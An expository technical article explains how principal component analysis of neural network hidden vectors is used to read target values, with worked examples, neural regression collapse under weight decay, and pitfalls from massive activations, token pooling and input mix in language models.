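# Reading target values from principal components of hidden representations: method, evidence and pitfalls

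## Hidden representations, principal components and readout weights

Principal component analysis (PCA) describes a set of points by the directions along which they differ most. Karl Pearson introduced it in 1901, and Harold Hotelling developed it independently in the 1930s. Researchers who study neural networks apply it to hidden vectors, which a network computes between its input and output. They usually plot each input as a dot, positioned along the first two directions and coloured by a value of interest, such as the age of a person in a scan, the energy of a molecule or the correctness of an answer. When the colours change smoothly across the plot, researchers often conclude that the network organises its inputs by that value. How far this conclusion holds depends on how the hidden vectors, the principal directions and the network's output weights relate to one another.

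### Hidden vectors and the readout layer

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and produces a new list. The list a layer produces for an input is called the hidden representation, or hidden vector, written h. Its length d is the width of the layer, which is 768 in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The layer therefore represents each input as a point in d-dimensional space.

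In a network that predicts one number, the final layer is usually linear:

ŷ = w·h + b

Here ŷ is the prediction, w is a vector of d readout weights, b is a constant, and w·h means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Moving h one unit in the direction of a unit vector u changes the prediction by w·u. If u is perpendicular to w, the prediction stays the same however far h moves along u. With 768 dimensions and one output, the last hidden vector can therefore vary in 767 mutually perpendicular directions without changing ŷ.

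The formula describes only the last layer of a model with one output. A classifier or a language model has many outputs, each with its own row of weights, so many more directions matter. A hidden vector from an earlier layer still passes through nonlinear layers, so no single w captures its effect on the output.

### Two meanings of "trajectory"

Many recent studies collect hidden vectors over the course of a run, and they use the word trajectory for two different objects.

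In one sense, a trajectory is the ordered list h_1, h_2, …, h_T of hidden vectors that a network produces step by step. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) defines a trajectory this way, collecting the hidden state at the last position of a chosen layer for each token that the model generates, up to 15,000 tokens. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, studied models that do intermediate reasoning in hidden vectors instead of written text, and each of their trajectories has six of these latent steps. In looped language models, which send a hidden vector through the same layers repeatedly, a step is one pass through the loop. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) plots these trajectories at early, middle and late token positions.

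The other object is a trajectory embedding, a single vector that summarises the whole run. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) builds one either by averaging the hidden vectors of all tokens or by keeping only the last token's vector. *Divergent Paths* (2026) builds one for AI agents, whose runs consist of actions and the environment's responses. A text encoder turns each action and response into a vector, a transformer processes the sequence, and an average over the steps gives one vector for forecasting whether the run will pass or fail. Because these vectors come from the encoder rather than the agent's hidden layers, a PCA of them describes how the encoder represents the run.

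The choice between the sequence and summary senses changes what PCA measures. A thousand runs of fifty steps give 50,000 points in the first and 1,000 in the second. With sequences, much of the variance may come from movement within each run, while a target such as correctness belongs to the whole run and has the same value at all fifty points. Averaging discards the order of the steps, so a run and its exact reverse have the same mean. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* subtracts each run's own mean from its states, which suits a study of the shape of individual runs but would erase any target that appears only as a constant offset between runs.

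### How PCA works

The calculation starts from n hidden vectors, h_1 to h_n.

1. Compute the mean vector h̄ and subtract it from every h_i. The cloud now has its centre at zero.
2. Form the covariance matrix C = (1/n) Σ (h_i − h̄)(h_i − h̄)ᵀ. It has d rows and d columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, that is, the unit vectors v_k for which C v_k = σ_k² v_k, and sort them by σ_k² from largest to smallest. These are the principal directions.
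4. Compute the component scores z_k = v_k·(h − h̄). The score is the coordinate of a centred hidden vector along v_k.
5. Divide each σ_k² by the sum of all of them. The result is the explained variance ratio of component k.

The variance of the points along any unit vector u is uᵀCu. When this variance is maximized with the length of u fixed at one, its gradient must be parallel to u, which gives Cu = λu for some number λ. The variance along such a u is λ, so the direction of greatest variance is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The next direction maximizes the variance among unit vectors at right angles to v_1, and so on. The scores z_k therefore have variance σ_k², and scores on different components are uncorrelated. Some software divides by n − 1 in the second step, which rescales every σ_k² by the same factor but doesn't change the directions or the ratios between variances.

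### An example with four points

Suppose a network estimates a person's age from a brain scan. It has two hidden units, p and q, and its readout is ŷ = 5p + 5q. The scans came from two machines, A and B. The table gives four scans, their hidden vectors, and the results of the calculation below.

| Input | h = (p, q) | Centred | z_1 | z_2 | Predicted age | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 5) | (2, 1) | 2.12 | 0.71 | 50 | A |
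| 2 | (4, 6) | (1, 2) | 2.12 | −0.71 | 50 | B |
| 3 | (1, 3) | (−2, −1) | −2.12 | −0.71 | 20 | B |
| 4 | (2, 2) | (−1, −2) | −2.12 | 0.71 | 20 | A |

The mean is (3, 4). The sum of the squared centred p values is 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 10, and the sum for q is also 10. The sum of the products of the centred p and q values is 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8. Dividing by four gives a covariance matrix with 2.5 on the diagonal and 2 off it. Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (4.5, 4.5), and by (1, −1) gives (0.5, −0.5), so both vectors are eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 4.5 and 0.5. Scaled to length one, they are v_1 = (1, 1)/√2 and v_2 = (1, −1)/√2. The total variance is 5, so the explained variance ratios are 90% and 10%.

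Both v_1 and −v_1 satisfy the eigenvector equation. Using −v_1 changes the sign of every z_1 score, so the two older people move from the right of the plot to the left and the two younger ones move to the right, while the distances between the points stay the same. The sign of a component is therefore arbitrary. Two programs can return mirror images of the same plot, and whether age rises to the left or to the right has no meaning. The sign of a correlation between a score and a target is arbitrary for the same reason.

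The calculation also did not use the last two columns. Shuffling the ages, or replacing them with unrelated numbers, would not change v_1, v_2 or any of the scores. The colours are added to the plot only after the scores are computed. This is a strength of the method, because the pattern cannot come from fitting to the labels, but it also means that PCA has no tendency to find the target unless the target accounts for a lot of variance.

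### From Elman to routine use

PCA of hidden layers is older than deep learning. In a 1991 paper on grammar, Elman trained a simple recurrent network, which receives its own previous hidden vector along with each new word, to predict the next word in artificial sentences with nested relative clauses. He followed the procedure above, freezing the weights, running the training set through the network, saving the 70-unit hidden vector after each word, and ordering the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix by eigenvalue. Along the second component, sentences with singular and plural subjects followed separate paths until the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer mattered for prediction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) include this work in the field's history in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. Blank (1997) explains in *Learning to See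 Analogies* that people can plot the activity of up to three hidden units directly but need a reduction such as PCA for more. In his own network, the first component alone separated the two kinds of letter part under study. The practice is now routine. *DynaWM* (2026), on locomotion over stairs, correlates the first component's scores with terrain height, and *Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize* (2026) plots the last-layer states of a visual reasoning model on the first two components.

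### Decodable, dominant, used

Researchers draw on a coloured PCA plot to support three claims that are easy to run together.

The weakest claim is that the target y can be decoded from the hidden representation h, meaning that some function of h, in the simplest case u·h + c, returns y for inputs that weren't used to fit the function. A stronger claim, about geometry, is that the target dominates the variance. This requires the target axis to lie along or close to the first principal component, v_1, and v_1 to account for a large share of the total variance. The claim that the model uses the direction is about computation, and it requires that changing h along that direction changes the output.

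For age in the four-point example, all three hold. The score z_1 separates the 50-year-olds from the 20-year-olds, it carries 90% of the variance, and v_1 is parallel to the readout weights (5, 5). If the pattern in the table continues for new inputs, the scanner is also perfectly decodable, because 1 + (p − q)/2 equals 1 for every scan from machine A and 0 for every scan from machine B. But the scanner difference lies entirely along v_2, which has 10% of the variance, and its correlation with z_1 is zero. The readout does not use it either, because w·v_2 = 0. Moving input 1 from (5, 5) to (4, 6) changes its apparent scanner from A to B, but the predicted age stays at 50.

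A component can explain most of the variance without the readout using it. Suppose the cloud is stretched fourfold along v_2, as might happen if the scanners differed more in contrast. The variance in that direction rises from 0.5 to 8, which makes the scanner direction the first component, with 64% of the total variance. A plot coloured by scanner now splits cleanly down the middle, but the predicted ages do not change.

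In Elman's network, the pattern that marked embedded clauses appeared in a plot of principal components 1 and 11, so a plot of only the first two would have missed it. The network's hidden states also distinguished two successive relative clauses, although, as Elman pointed out, predicting the next word did not require any information from the earlier clause. He cited a similar result by Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, whose network preserved details of the path by which it had reached a state. The outputs may still have depended on distinctions that the task did not require, but plots of the hidden states cannot show whether they did.

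A smooth gradient along z_1 is decent evidence that the target is decodable, at least for the inputs in the plot. Together with the explained variance ratio, it is also evidence about dominance. The correlation in *DynaWM* is this kind of evidence about terrain height, but it doesn't show how much the controller relies on that direction. Testing for use requires the readout weights at the last layer, where the prediction splits into one contribution per component, or an intervention on h at earlier layers. A missing gradient is weaker evidence than a visible one, because a decodable target can lie in a component that nobody plotted. Barez and colleagues say that using PCA to find features assumes "variance aligns with features". They doubt that this assumption fits neural networks in general, partly because much of the information of interest depends on context and partly because real features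 overlap while principal directions must be perpendicular. Training can push the target into the leading components, an effect known as regression collapse, but this is a property of certain networks and not of PCA.

A linear probe is a linear model that researchers fit with labels to predict y from h, so it tests decodability directly. It can find a target in a direction with hardly any variance, whereas PCA ranks directions by variance and ignores the labels. In the original four-point example, a probe for the scanner would return the direction (1, −1), which PCA ranks last. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) applies a linear probe to the final token's hidden state to test whether correct and incorrect reasoning are linearly separable. However, a probe with many free weights can fit chance patterns in the labels. A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information either, and Barez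 and colleagues treat probes as a source of hypotheses for causal tests.

Some studies combine the two methods. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* trains its main probes on the scores of the first 64 components, then converts the weights back to the original space, so the converted probes have zero weight outside those 64 directions. If the four-point example kept only its first component, no probe could recover the scanner.

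## When training makes the target the main axis of variation

Training a network to predict a target often makes that target account for a large share of the variance in the last hidden vectors. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) described this effect in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* and named it neural regression collapse. By the end of training, the last hidden vectors of their networks varied in about as many directions as there were targets. If a network has one target, such as age, the vectors lie close to a single line in a space of several hundred dimensions.

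The name comes from neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in classifiers in 2020. Late in training, the last-layer vectors of each class converge to their class mean, the class means become equally distant from one another, and the readout weights align with those means. Regression has no classes, so it needs different measures of collapse.

### Three conditions and six datasets

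In a network with m targets and the final layer ŷ = Wh + b, regression collapse consists of three conditions, NRC1 to NRC3. Each row of the matrix W holds the readout weights for one target.

NRC1 is the average squared distance of the hidden vectors h_i, each scaled to length one, from the subspace that the first m principal directions span. The average is over the training examples, and it falls to zero as the vectors collapse into the subspace. NRC2 is the same average for the subspace that the rows of W span. With one target, both subspaces are lines. If both measures reach zero, every hidden vector is a multiple of w and v_1 is parallel to w.

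NRC3 is a condition on the readout weights W. In a collapsed network, WWᵀ, which holds the dot products between the rows of W, is proportional to Σ^{1/2} − γ^{1/2}I. Σ is the covariance matrix of the targets, Σ^{1/2} is the matrix that gives Σ when multiplied by itself, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a constant between zero and the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. The correlations between targets therefore determine the angles between their readout weights. With one target, both matrices are single numbers, so the condition is trivially true.

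Andriopoulos and colleagues looked for these conditions in six datasets. In the three robot tasks, the network learns to imitate an expert controller by predicting the torques that the controller applies to the joints.

| Dataset | Input | Targets | Examples | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | State of a swimming robot | 2 torques | 1,000 | Four-layer, 256 units wide |
| Reacher | State of a two-jointed arm | 2 torques | 1,000 | Four-layer, 256 units wide |
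| Hopper | State of a one-legged robot | 3 torques | 10,000 | Four-layer, 256 units wide |
| CARLA 1D | Image from a driving simulator | Speed | 600,000 | ResNet-18 |
| CARLA 2D | Image from a driving simulator | Speed, steering angle | 600,000 | ResNet-18 |
| UTKFace | Photograph of a face | Age | About 25,000 | ResNet-34 |

The ResNets are standard convolutional image networks with the final classifier replaced by a linear readout. In all six datasets, the measures fell towards zero during training, leaving aside NRC3 for the two datasets with one target. Andriopoulos and colleagues also tracked the explained variance ratios of the first five components. After a short period of training, each of the first m components accounted for substantial variance and the others for very little or none. For age in UTKFace and speed in CARLA 1D, m is one, so the first component accounted for nearly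 all the variance.

These networks were all trained with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights that practitioners routinely add to limit overfitting. When the researchers set it to zero, the collapse did not appear, although they still saw a slight tendency toward it, which they attributed to gradient descent's bias toward solutions with small norms. A small increase above zero brought the collapse back.

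### The unconstrained feature model with one target

Weight decay has this effect because hidden variation that doesn't help the prediction still costs something. The unconstrained feature model makes the argument exact. It replaces all the layers below the last one with a free choice of hidden vectors, as though the network could produce any h_i for any input. The justification is that large networks can approximate almost any function. For n examples and one target, the loss is:

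L = (1/2n) Σ (w·h_i + b − y_i)² + (λ_H/2n) Σ ‖h_i‖² + (λ_W/2) ‖w‖²

The sums run over the examples. The first term is the squared prediction error, and the other two penalise long hidden vectors and large readout weights, with strengths λ_H and λ_W. Andriopoulos and colleagues give the minimum for any number of targets. With one target, a few steps of algebra are enough to find it.

1. The loss has no penalty on b, and its best value is the mean target, ȳ. The hidden vectors then only need to supply the deviation y_i − ȳ.
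2. Split h_i into a part along w and a part perpendicular to w. The perpendicular part leaves the prediction unchanged but adds to ‖h_i‖², so at the minimum it is zero and h_i = a_i w for some number a_i.
3. For a fixed w, the best a_i is (y_i − ȳ)/(‖w‖² + λ_H). An input with an average target needs no hidden vector at all, because b already gives the right answer. The further the target lies from the mean, the longer h_i must be, so ‖h_i‖ is proportional to |y_i − ȳ|.
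4. Substituting this into L leaves a function of ‖w‖² alone. Its minimum is at ‖w‖² + λ_H = σ_y √(λ_H/λ_W), where σ_y is the standard deviation of the target.

With σ_y = 2 and λ_W = λ_H = 0.01, the last step gives ‖w‖² + 0.01 = 2, so ‖w‖² = 1.99 and ‖w‖ ≈ 1.41. The hidden vectors are h_i = w(y_i − ȳ)/2.

| y − ȳ | h | Score z_1 | ŷ − ȳ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −w | −1.41 | −1.99 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
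| 2 | w | 1.41 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 2w | 2.82 | 3.98 |

Every point lies on the line along w, so the first principal direction is w/‖w‖ (or its negative) and the first component explains 100% of the variance. The score z_1 is an exact linear function of the target. The predictions are slightly closer to the mean than the targets are, since w·h_i = 1.99(y_i − ȳ)/2 = 0.995(y_i − ȳ). In general, each prediction's deviation from the mean is the target's deviation multiplied by 1 − √(λ_W λ_H)/σ_y.

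Raising both penalties to 1 would lower this factor to 0.5, so the network would predict only half of each deviation from the mean. The first component would still hold 100% of the variance, so an explained variance ratio near 100% does not show that the predictions are accurate. Once λ_W λ_H exceeds σ_y² (in this example, when both penalties are above 2), the best solution is w = 0 and h = 0, and the model predicts the mean for every input.

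Real networks differ from this model in two ways. Weight decay acts on the weights in every layer and only indirectly on h, and most networks apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, before the readout. Vectors without negative entries cannot average to zero unless they are all zero, so in such a network |y − ȳ| can at best match the distance of h from its mean h̄, not the length of h. To test the theory under its own assumptions, Andriopoulos and colleagues removed the last ReLU and penalised h and W directly instead of using weight decay. Collapse again depended on the size of the penalty, as the model predicts.

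### Without regularisation

With λ_W = λ_H = 0, step 2 of the derivation fails because the part of h_i perpendicular to w no longer increases the loss. For any nonzero w, the loss is zero whenever the part of each h_i along w gives the right prediction, whatever the rest of h_i contains. There are infinitely many such solutions, and most of them do not collapse.

If the true ages in the stretched version of the four-point brain-scan example are 50 and 20, the network makes no errors, even though the scanner direction accounts for 64% of the variance and age for only 36%.

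With any positive penalty on h, however small, the best solution removes the scanner difference. The set of best solutions changes abruptly at zero, where a perpendicular part of any size is equally good. As the penalties shrink towards zero in a fixed proportion to each other, the minimum approaches the collapsed solution. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* that this limit is the solution with the shortest hidden vectors, which has no perpendicular part. In practice, a tiny penalty acts slowly, and in the 2024 experiments the networks with very small weight decay trained for many more epochs. A network that stops training early may keep much of the variation that is absent from the theoretical optimum.

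### Several correlated targets

With m targets, the hidden vectors in the unconstrained feature model occupy an m-dimensional subspace, but the principal directions within it need not correspond to individual targets. Andriopoulos and colleagues derive a solution in which the hidden vectors are a linear function of the targets, and the principal components follow from it. Let τ_1 ≥ τ_2 ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the target covariance Σ. If λ_W λ_H is below the smallest eigenvalue, principal component k of the hidden vectors corresponds to principal component k of the targets, and its variance is proportional to √τ_k − √(λ_W λ_H).

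Suppose a network predicts two torques, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are 1.6, for the sum of the torques, and 0.4, for their difference. With very small penalties, the variances of the two hidden components are in the ratio √1.6 to √0.4, which is 2 to 1. The first component has 67% of the variance and follows the sum. Its correlation with each torque is 0.89, so a plot coloured by either torque would look as if that torque had its own axis.

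The readout weights have the same structure. In this example the rows w_1 and w_2 are about 71 degrees apart, and v_1 lies halfway between them, about 35 degrees from each. A researcher who compares v_1 with w_1 alone will find a partial match, even though the network has collapsed completely.

If the targets are uncorrelated and have different variances, each component matches one target. The order of the components then depends on the targets' units, since recording a speed in metres per second instead of kilometres per hour divides its variance by about 13. If two uncorrelated targets have equal variances, their components tie, and PCA can return any pair of perpendicular axes in the plane. Whitening the targets, which makes them uncorrelated with variance 1, creates such ties. *Neural Multivariate Regression with Multi-Task Learning and Target Preprocessing*, presented at the ICLR conference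 in 2026, uses the unconstrained feature model to identify when whitening or normalising the targets reduces training error. Even when whitening improves accuracy, it can remove the differences in variance that would make one target match the first component.

### Collapse in earlier layers

The theory covers only the last hidden vector, but researchers often plot earlier layers. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, extended the measurements to every layer, using four measures numbered NRC1 to NRC4. This numbering does not match the 2024 numbering, so the table uses names.

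| Measure | Calculation at a given layer | Value after collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Noise component | Share of variance outside the first m principal components | Near 0 |
| Target alignment | Centred kernel alignment between hidden vectors and targets, a similarity score that ignores rotation and overall scale | Near 1 |
| Weight alignment | Average cosine of the angles between the first m principal directions and the m input directions to which the weights respond most | Near 1 |
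| Linear predictability | Squared error of the best linear fit from hidden vectors to targets | Close to the training error of the whole network |

The noise component is one minus the sum of the first m explained variance ratios, so it can be computed directly from PCA output. A low value shows only that most of the variance lies in a few dimensions. Target alignment shows whether those dimensions are related to the target, and weight alignment shows whether the network's weights respond to them.

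Rangamani and Unal trained eight-layer networks on the three robot tasks, a ResNet-18 on 50,000 CARLA images with two targets, and a ResNet-34 on UTKFace. They call a layer collapsed when its noise component is close to zero. The first collapsed layer differed between models, but it was towards the output and before the last hidden layer. From that layer onwards, all four conditions held. Layers nearer the input still carried variance in many other directions. An early layer can therefore lack a leading target axis even when layers near the output have fully collapsed. The networks began to show collapse only after their training and test losses had levelled off.

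Some sets of targets contain less information than their number suggests. The four targets in the SGEMM dataset are measured running times of the same matrix-multiplication program on a graphics processor, and they are so strongly correlated that they amount to one quantity. In the collapsed layers, the hidden vectors concentrated along one dimension. In a synthetic dataset with ten targets built from two underlying dimensions, they concentrated along two. The first component in the SGEMM network is thus best read as overall running time rather than any one measurement, since a plot coloured by any of the four would show a clean gradient.

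Rangamani and Unal conclude that weight decay is necessary for collapse throughout these layers. Their ResNet-18 on CARLA collapsed with a weight decay of 0.005. With 0.0005, 0.00005 or zero, the noise component stayed high and the weights did not align with the hidden vectors, although these models also reached low training and test losses. On SGEMM, however, the noise component fell towards zero even without weight decay, though in later layers than with it. The weights aligned only at the highest setting, 0.001. These results therefore support the necessity claim well for the full set of conditions, but variance can concentrate in a few directions without weight decay, at least when the targets are this simple.

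In *Geometric Analysis*, Andriopoulos and colleagues report that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and greater depth can each produce collapse with little or no weight decay. No one has yet proved that collapse is optimal in the earlier layers of a regression network. For classifiers with more than two classes, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli found solutions of even lower rank that do not show neural collapse, so the argument for the last layer can't be assumed to hold for earlier ones.

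### The dispute over generalisation

If collapse removes everything except the target, it might help a network on new inputs. Rangamani and Unal take their results to mean that networks that find the one real dimension behind four outputs have learned the structure of the task instead of memorising examples. Their collapsed models had only a small gap between training and test error.

Andriopoulos and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in the later paper, *Geometric Properties of Neural Multivariate Regression* (ICLR 2026). On five simulated robot tasks, the networks with the most collapsed hidden vectors had the highest test error. To explain this, they compared the intrinsic dimension of the hidden vectors with that of the targets.

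Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a point's position within a set, even if the set is curved. The rail of a spiral staircase curves through three dimensions, so PCA would need three components to describe it, but one number, the distance along the rail, locates any point on it. The study estimates this dimension from nearest neighbours. For each point, it divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest one. If the points are spread evenly over a D-dimensional set at this scale, the probability that the ratio is at most μ is 1 − μ^(−D), and fitting this formula to the observed ratios gives D. The two distances tend to be closer when D is larger.

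The estimated intrinsic dimension of the targets was 2.00 in Swimmer, 2.92 in Hopper, which has three targets, and 5.27 in HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot with six. In collapsed networks, the intrinsic dimension of the hidden vectors was at or below that of the targets, and it kept falling as weight decay increased, even after NRC1 was almost zero. In some Swimmer and Hopper networks, all the hidden vectors lay along a single curve. In one HalfCheetah network, their intrinsic dimension was only 3.6.

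Such a network cannot represent its targets fully, because its readout is a smooth function and a smooth function cannot map a lower-dimensional set onto all of a higher-dimensional one. If the hidden vectors lie on a curve, the predictions for two torques also lie on a curve, while the true pairs of torques fill an area, so the network cannot output most of them. Andriopoulos and colleagues call these networks over-compressed. The networks had high training error as well as high test error, which shows that they were underfitting.

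In the unconstrained feature model, this can begin when λ_W λ_H exceeds the smallest eigenvalue of the target covariance. Below that threshold, the hidden vectors are an invertible linear function of the targets, so no direction is lost. Above it, the model drops the direction in which the targets vary least. In the example with two torques, penalties of 0.8 give λ_W λ_H = 0.64, which lies between the eigenvalues 0.4 and 1.6. The network then keeps the sum of the torques and discards their difference, and the first component holds all of the variance. Because the model's hidden vectors are always a linear function of the targets, it cannot produce the curves found in the Swimmer and Hopper experiments.

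When the hidden vectors had a higher intrinsic dimension than the targets, the effect on test error depended on the data. With only 1,000 HalfCheetah examples, or with noisy targets derived from CIFAR-10 images, test error was lowest when the two dimensions were about equal. With 20,000 HalfCheetah examples, or with clean targets derived from images of handwritten digits, test error kept falling as the dimension of the hidden vectors rose. Collapse down to the dimension of the targets can therefore help when data are scarce or noisy, so the abstract's claim that collapse "consistently degrades performance" is too broad.

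On this account, the two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The SGEMM network of Rangamani and Unal compressed four outputs into one dimension, but those outputs had only about one dimension of content, so the compression lost nothing essential. The small gap they found between training and test error also does not show that collapsed models predict better. The uncollapsed CARLA models did well too, and in the synthetic experiment, too much weight decay caused collapse and raised both training and test error. The evidence that over-compression is harmful is stronger, but both studies induced collapse mainly by changing weight decay, which also restricts the network in other ways. The robot experiments in *Geometric Analysis* used a single random seed and do not establish how much of the extra error comes from the geometry itself.

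Zhang, Yan and Yao (2025), in *Improving Deep Regression with Tightness*, study how widely hidden vectors spread among inputs with the same target value. They report that typical regression losses do not reduce this spread enough, and that preserving the order of the targets in the representation reduces it and improves performance. These results support removing variation unrelated to the target, and suggest that ordinary training may leave much of it in place.

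The dispute matters less for a network with one continuous target. The main experiments in *Geometric Analysis* all have at least two targets. With one target, the features need only one dimension, so a line is enough. In the unconstrained feature model, the features can collapse further only to a single point, where the network predicts the mean for every input.

### What this implies for a coloured plot

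Training a regressor with weight decay is expected to produce a first component that follows the target. If researchers plot the last hidden vectors of an age estimator and find age along the first component, they have confirmed that the network resembles other regressors, but they have not found a separate reason for it to organise faces by age. They would learn more if the axis were missing, since the cause could be weak regularisation, short training, a layer too far from the output, or several targets that share the leading components. The axis could also be missing because they plotted new inputs, as the original measures of collapse describe the training examples.

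Other labels can also correlate with the first component because they correlate with the target. In a fully collapsed network with one target, z_1 is a linear function of age, so any label's correlation with z_1 has the same size as its correlation with age. If grey hair has a correlation of 0.7 with age in the photographs, its correlation with z_1 will also be 0.7 in size. The plot coloured by grey hair will show a gradient even if the network has no separate representation of hair colour.

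This reasoning applies only to targets used in training. Language models are also commonly trained with weight decay, but their loss measures next-token prediction. Step 2 of the derivation removes whatever the readout does not need for the training target, and it does not guarantee a direction for the correctness of an answer or the difficulty of a question. Such a property may still account for a large share of the variance, for example because it affects many of the tokens the model has to predict. But regression collapse gives no reason to expect this, so a leading axis for correctness in a language model needs a separate explanation. Possible explanations include sampling and outlier dimensions.

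## Computing the projection: layer, inputs, scaling and sample size

A leading component can depend on how researchers compute the projection as well as on the network. They choose a layer, a token or an average over tokens, a set of inputs, a way to centre and scale the vectors, and the data used to fit the axes. Each choice affects which direction has the most variance. With too few inputs, the direction PCA returns may be mostly noise.

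### The layer

The last hidden vector is the natural choice for studying the prediction, because the readout weights act on it directly. Earlier layers are useful for finding where in the network a property first appears. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, usually rescale each vector in a final normalisation step just before the readout, so "the last hidden vector" can mean the vector before or after that step.

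In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) computed the first principal component's share of the variance at every layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model with layers numbered 0 to 11. They used 65,705 token vectors from 88 articles and repeated the calculation on three untrained copies of the model with random weights.

| Vectors | Trained model | Untrained models |
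|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.2–4.9% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 3.9–5.0% |
| Layer 3 | 92.7% | 3.8–4.9% |
| Layer 6 | 92.4% | 3.8–4.4% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 4.0–4.5% |
| Layer 11 | 64.0% | 4.1–4.4% |
| After final normalisation | 6.0% | 3.9–4.1% |

The cause is massive activations, which *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes as a handful of coordinates with values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, concentrated at one token position and nearly the same for every input. They give the attention layers a default token to attend to. Early feed-forward layers write them into the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output, so they persist from layer to layer.

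A few such tokens can dominate the variance. Suppose 1% of tokens lie 50 units away from the rest in a fixed direction, while the vectors in each group have a total variance of 1 around their own mean. The separation adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 50², or about 25, to the total variance, so the first component holds roughly 96% of it. Final normalisation removes this effect by dividing each vector by its own size, which gives all vectors the same length apart from learned adjustments to each coordinate.

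In these layers, the first component mostly measures vector length. Delisle and Tan found an absolute correlation above 0.999 between z_1 and length in Pythia-1.4B, a larger model of the same family. The first component held nearly all the variance but was almost useless for recognising sentiment, news topic and emotion in four datasets. Linear classifiers trained on this model's vectors averaged 83.9% accuracy both with the whole vector and without the first component. With the first component alone, they averaged 38.7%, roughly what guessing would give.

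The strength of this effect varies with the model and how it was trained. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest single coordinate has an average share of about 9%, ranging from 1% to 17% across models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), one or two components were enough to reach 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with very large values there, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B. Models whose values grew gradually, such as Llama-3-8B, required hundreds. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, Park and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model without the usual outliers by changing the optimiser.

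Two warning signs are a sharp change in the first component's share of variance between neighbouring layers and a close match between z_1 and vector length. Comparing the model with an untrained one shows whether training produced the dominant direction, but not whether that direction is related to the target.

### Tokens and pooling

The last token's vector is the usual choice for a question about a model's answer, because it can draw on all the earlier tokens and the model predicts the next word from it. An average over all tokens suits a property that is spread across a text. Using every token separately adds the variation within each text and includes the extreme tokens.

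The simplest remedy for massive activations is to drop those tokens. Delisle and Tan recomputed PCA on middle-layer vectors, first without the first position and then also without special tokens, the markers a tokenizer adds to a text.

| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
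| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first position works in GPT-2 but fails in Qwen-2.5-7B, where extreme vectors also occur at other positions. Even within one model, its effect depends on the setup. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama without its usual start marker, dropping the first position lowered the share only from 98% to 91%.

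Filtering vectors by length is more general. In Qwen3-8B, removing vectors more than five times as long as the median took out 0.8% of the tokens and cut the first component's share at layer 7 from 99.7% to 2.9%. The cutoff can matter. At layer 30, a cutoff of ten times the median brought the share down to 8%, while a cutoff of twenty times left it at 75%. After either kind of removal, the plot describes how ordinary tokens differ from one another, which is often more useful, but it no longer describes the whole set of vectors.

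Averaging over a run can also make the run's length a principal component. Suppose the first token of every run lies 3,000 units from the other tokens, always in the same direction. It has weight 1/T in an average over T tokens, so it moves the average by 3,000/T, or 30 units for a run of 100 tokens and 6 for a run of 500. If the averages otherwise vary by only a few units, z_1 follows 1/T. If the model also writes more on hard questions and gets more of them wrong, a plot coloured by correctness will show a gradient even if the vectors contain no other information about correctness.

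Gradual drift has a similar effect. If the hidden vector at position t is a + bt, for fixed vectors a and b, the average over a run of T tokens is a + b(T + 1)/2 and the last vector is a + bT. Both move along b as runs get longer, so switching from the average to the last token does not help. Hidden vectors do contain information about position. In eight language models, Delisle and Tan could predict the logarithm of a token's position from its vector with an R² (the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for) of 0.92 to 0.99. Their test does not show that position dominates the variance of pooled vectors.

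Text length changes the result even without pooling. At layer 6 of Pythia-160M, the first component's share was 88% for chunks of 128 tokens, 67% for 512 and 33% for 2,049. A likely reason is that the extreme tokens make up a smaller fraction of a longer text.

To check for a length component, researchers can colour the same plot by T and correlate z_1 with both T and 1/T. They can also repeat the analysis on runs of similar length, or take the same number of tokens from each run. Regressing length out of the vectors is riskier because it also removes any part of the target that correlates with length.

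### The mix of inputs

PCA weights every input equally, so the axes depend partly on how many inputs of each kind there are. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) studied how a model's hidden state changes from round to round of a game. The researchers averaged the vectors within conditions before fitting PCA, because fitting it to all the individual games would have mixed in variance from games, layers and conditions. The first component explained 27.8% of the variance in these averages when the model did little reasoning and 19.6% when it did more. Individual games may vary much more in other directions.

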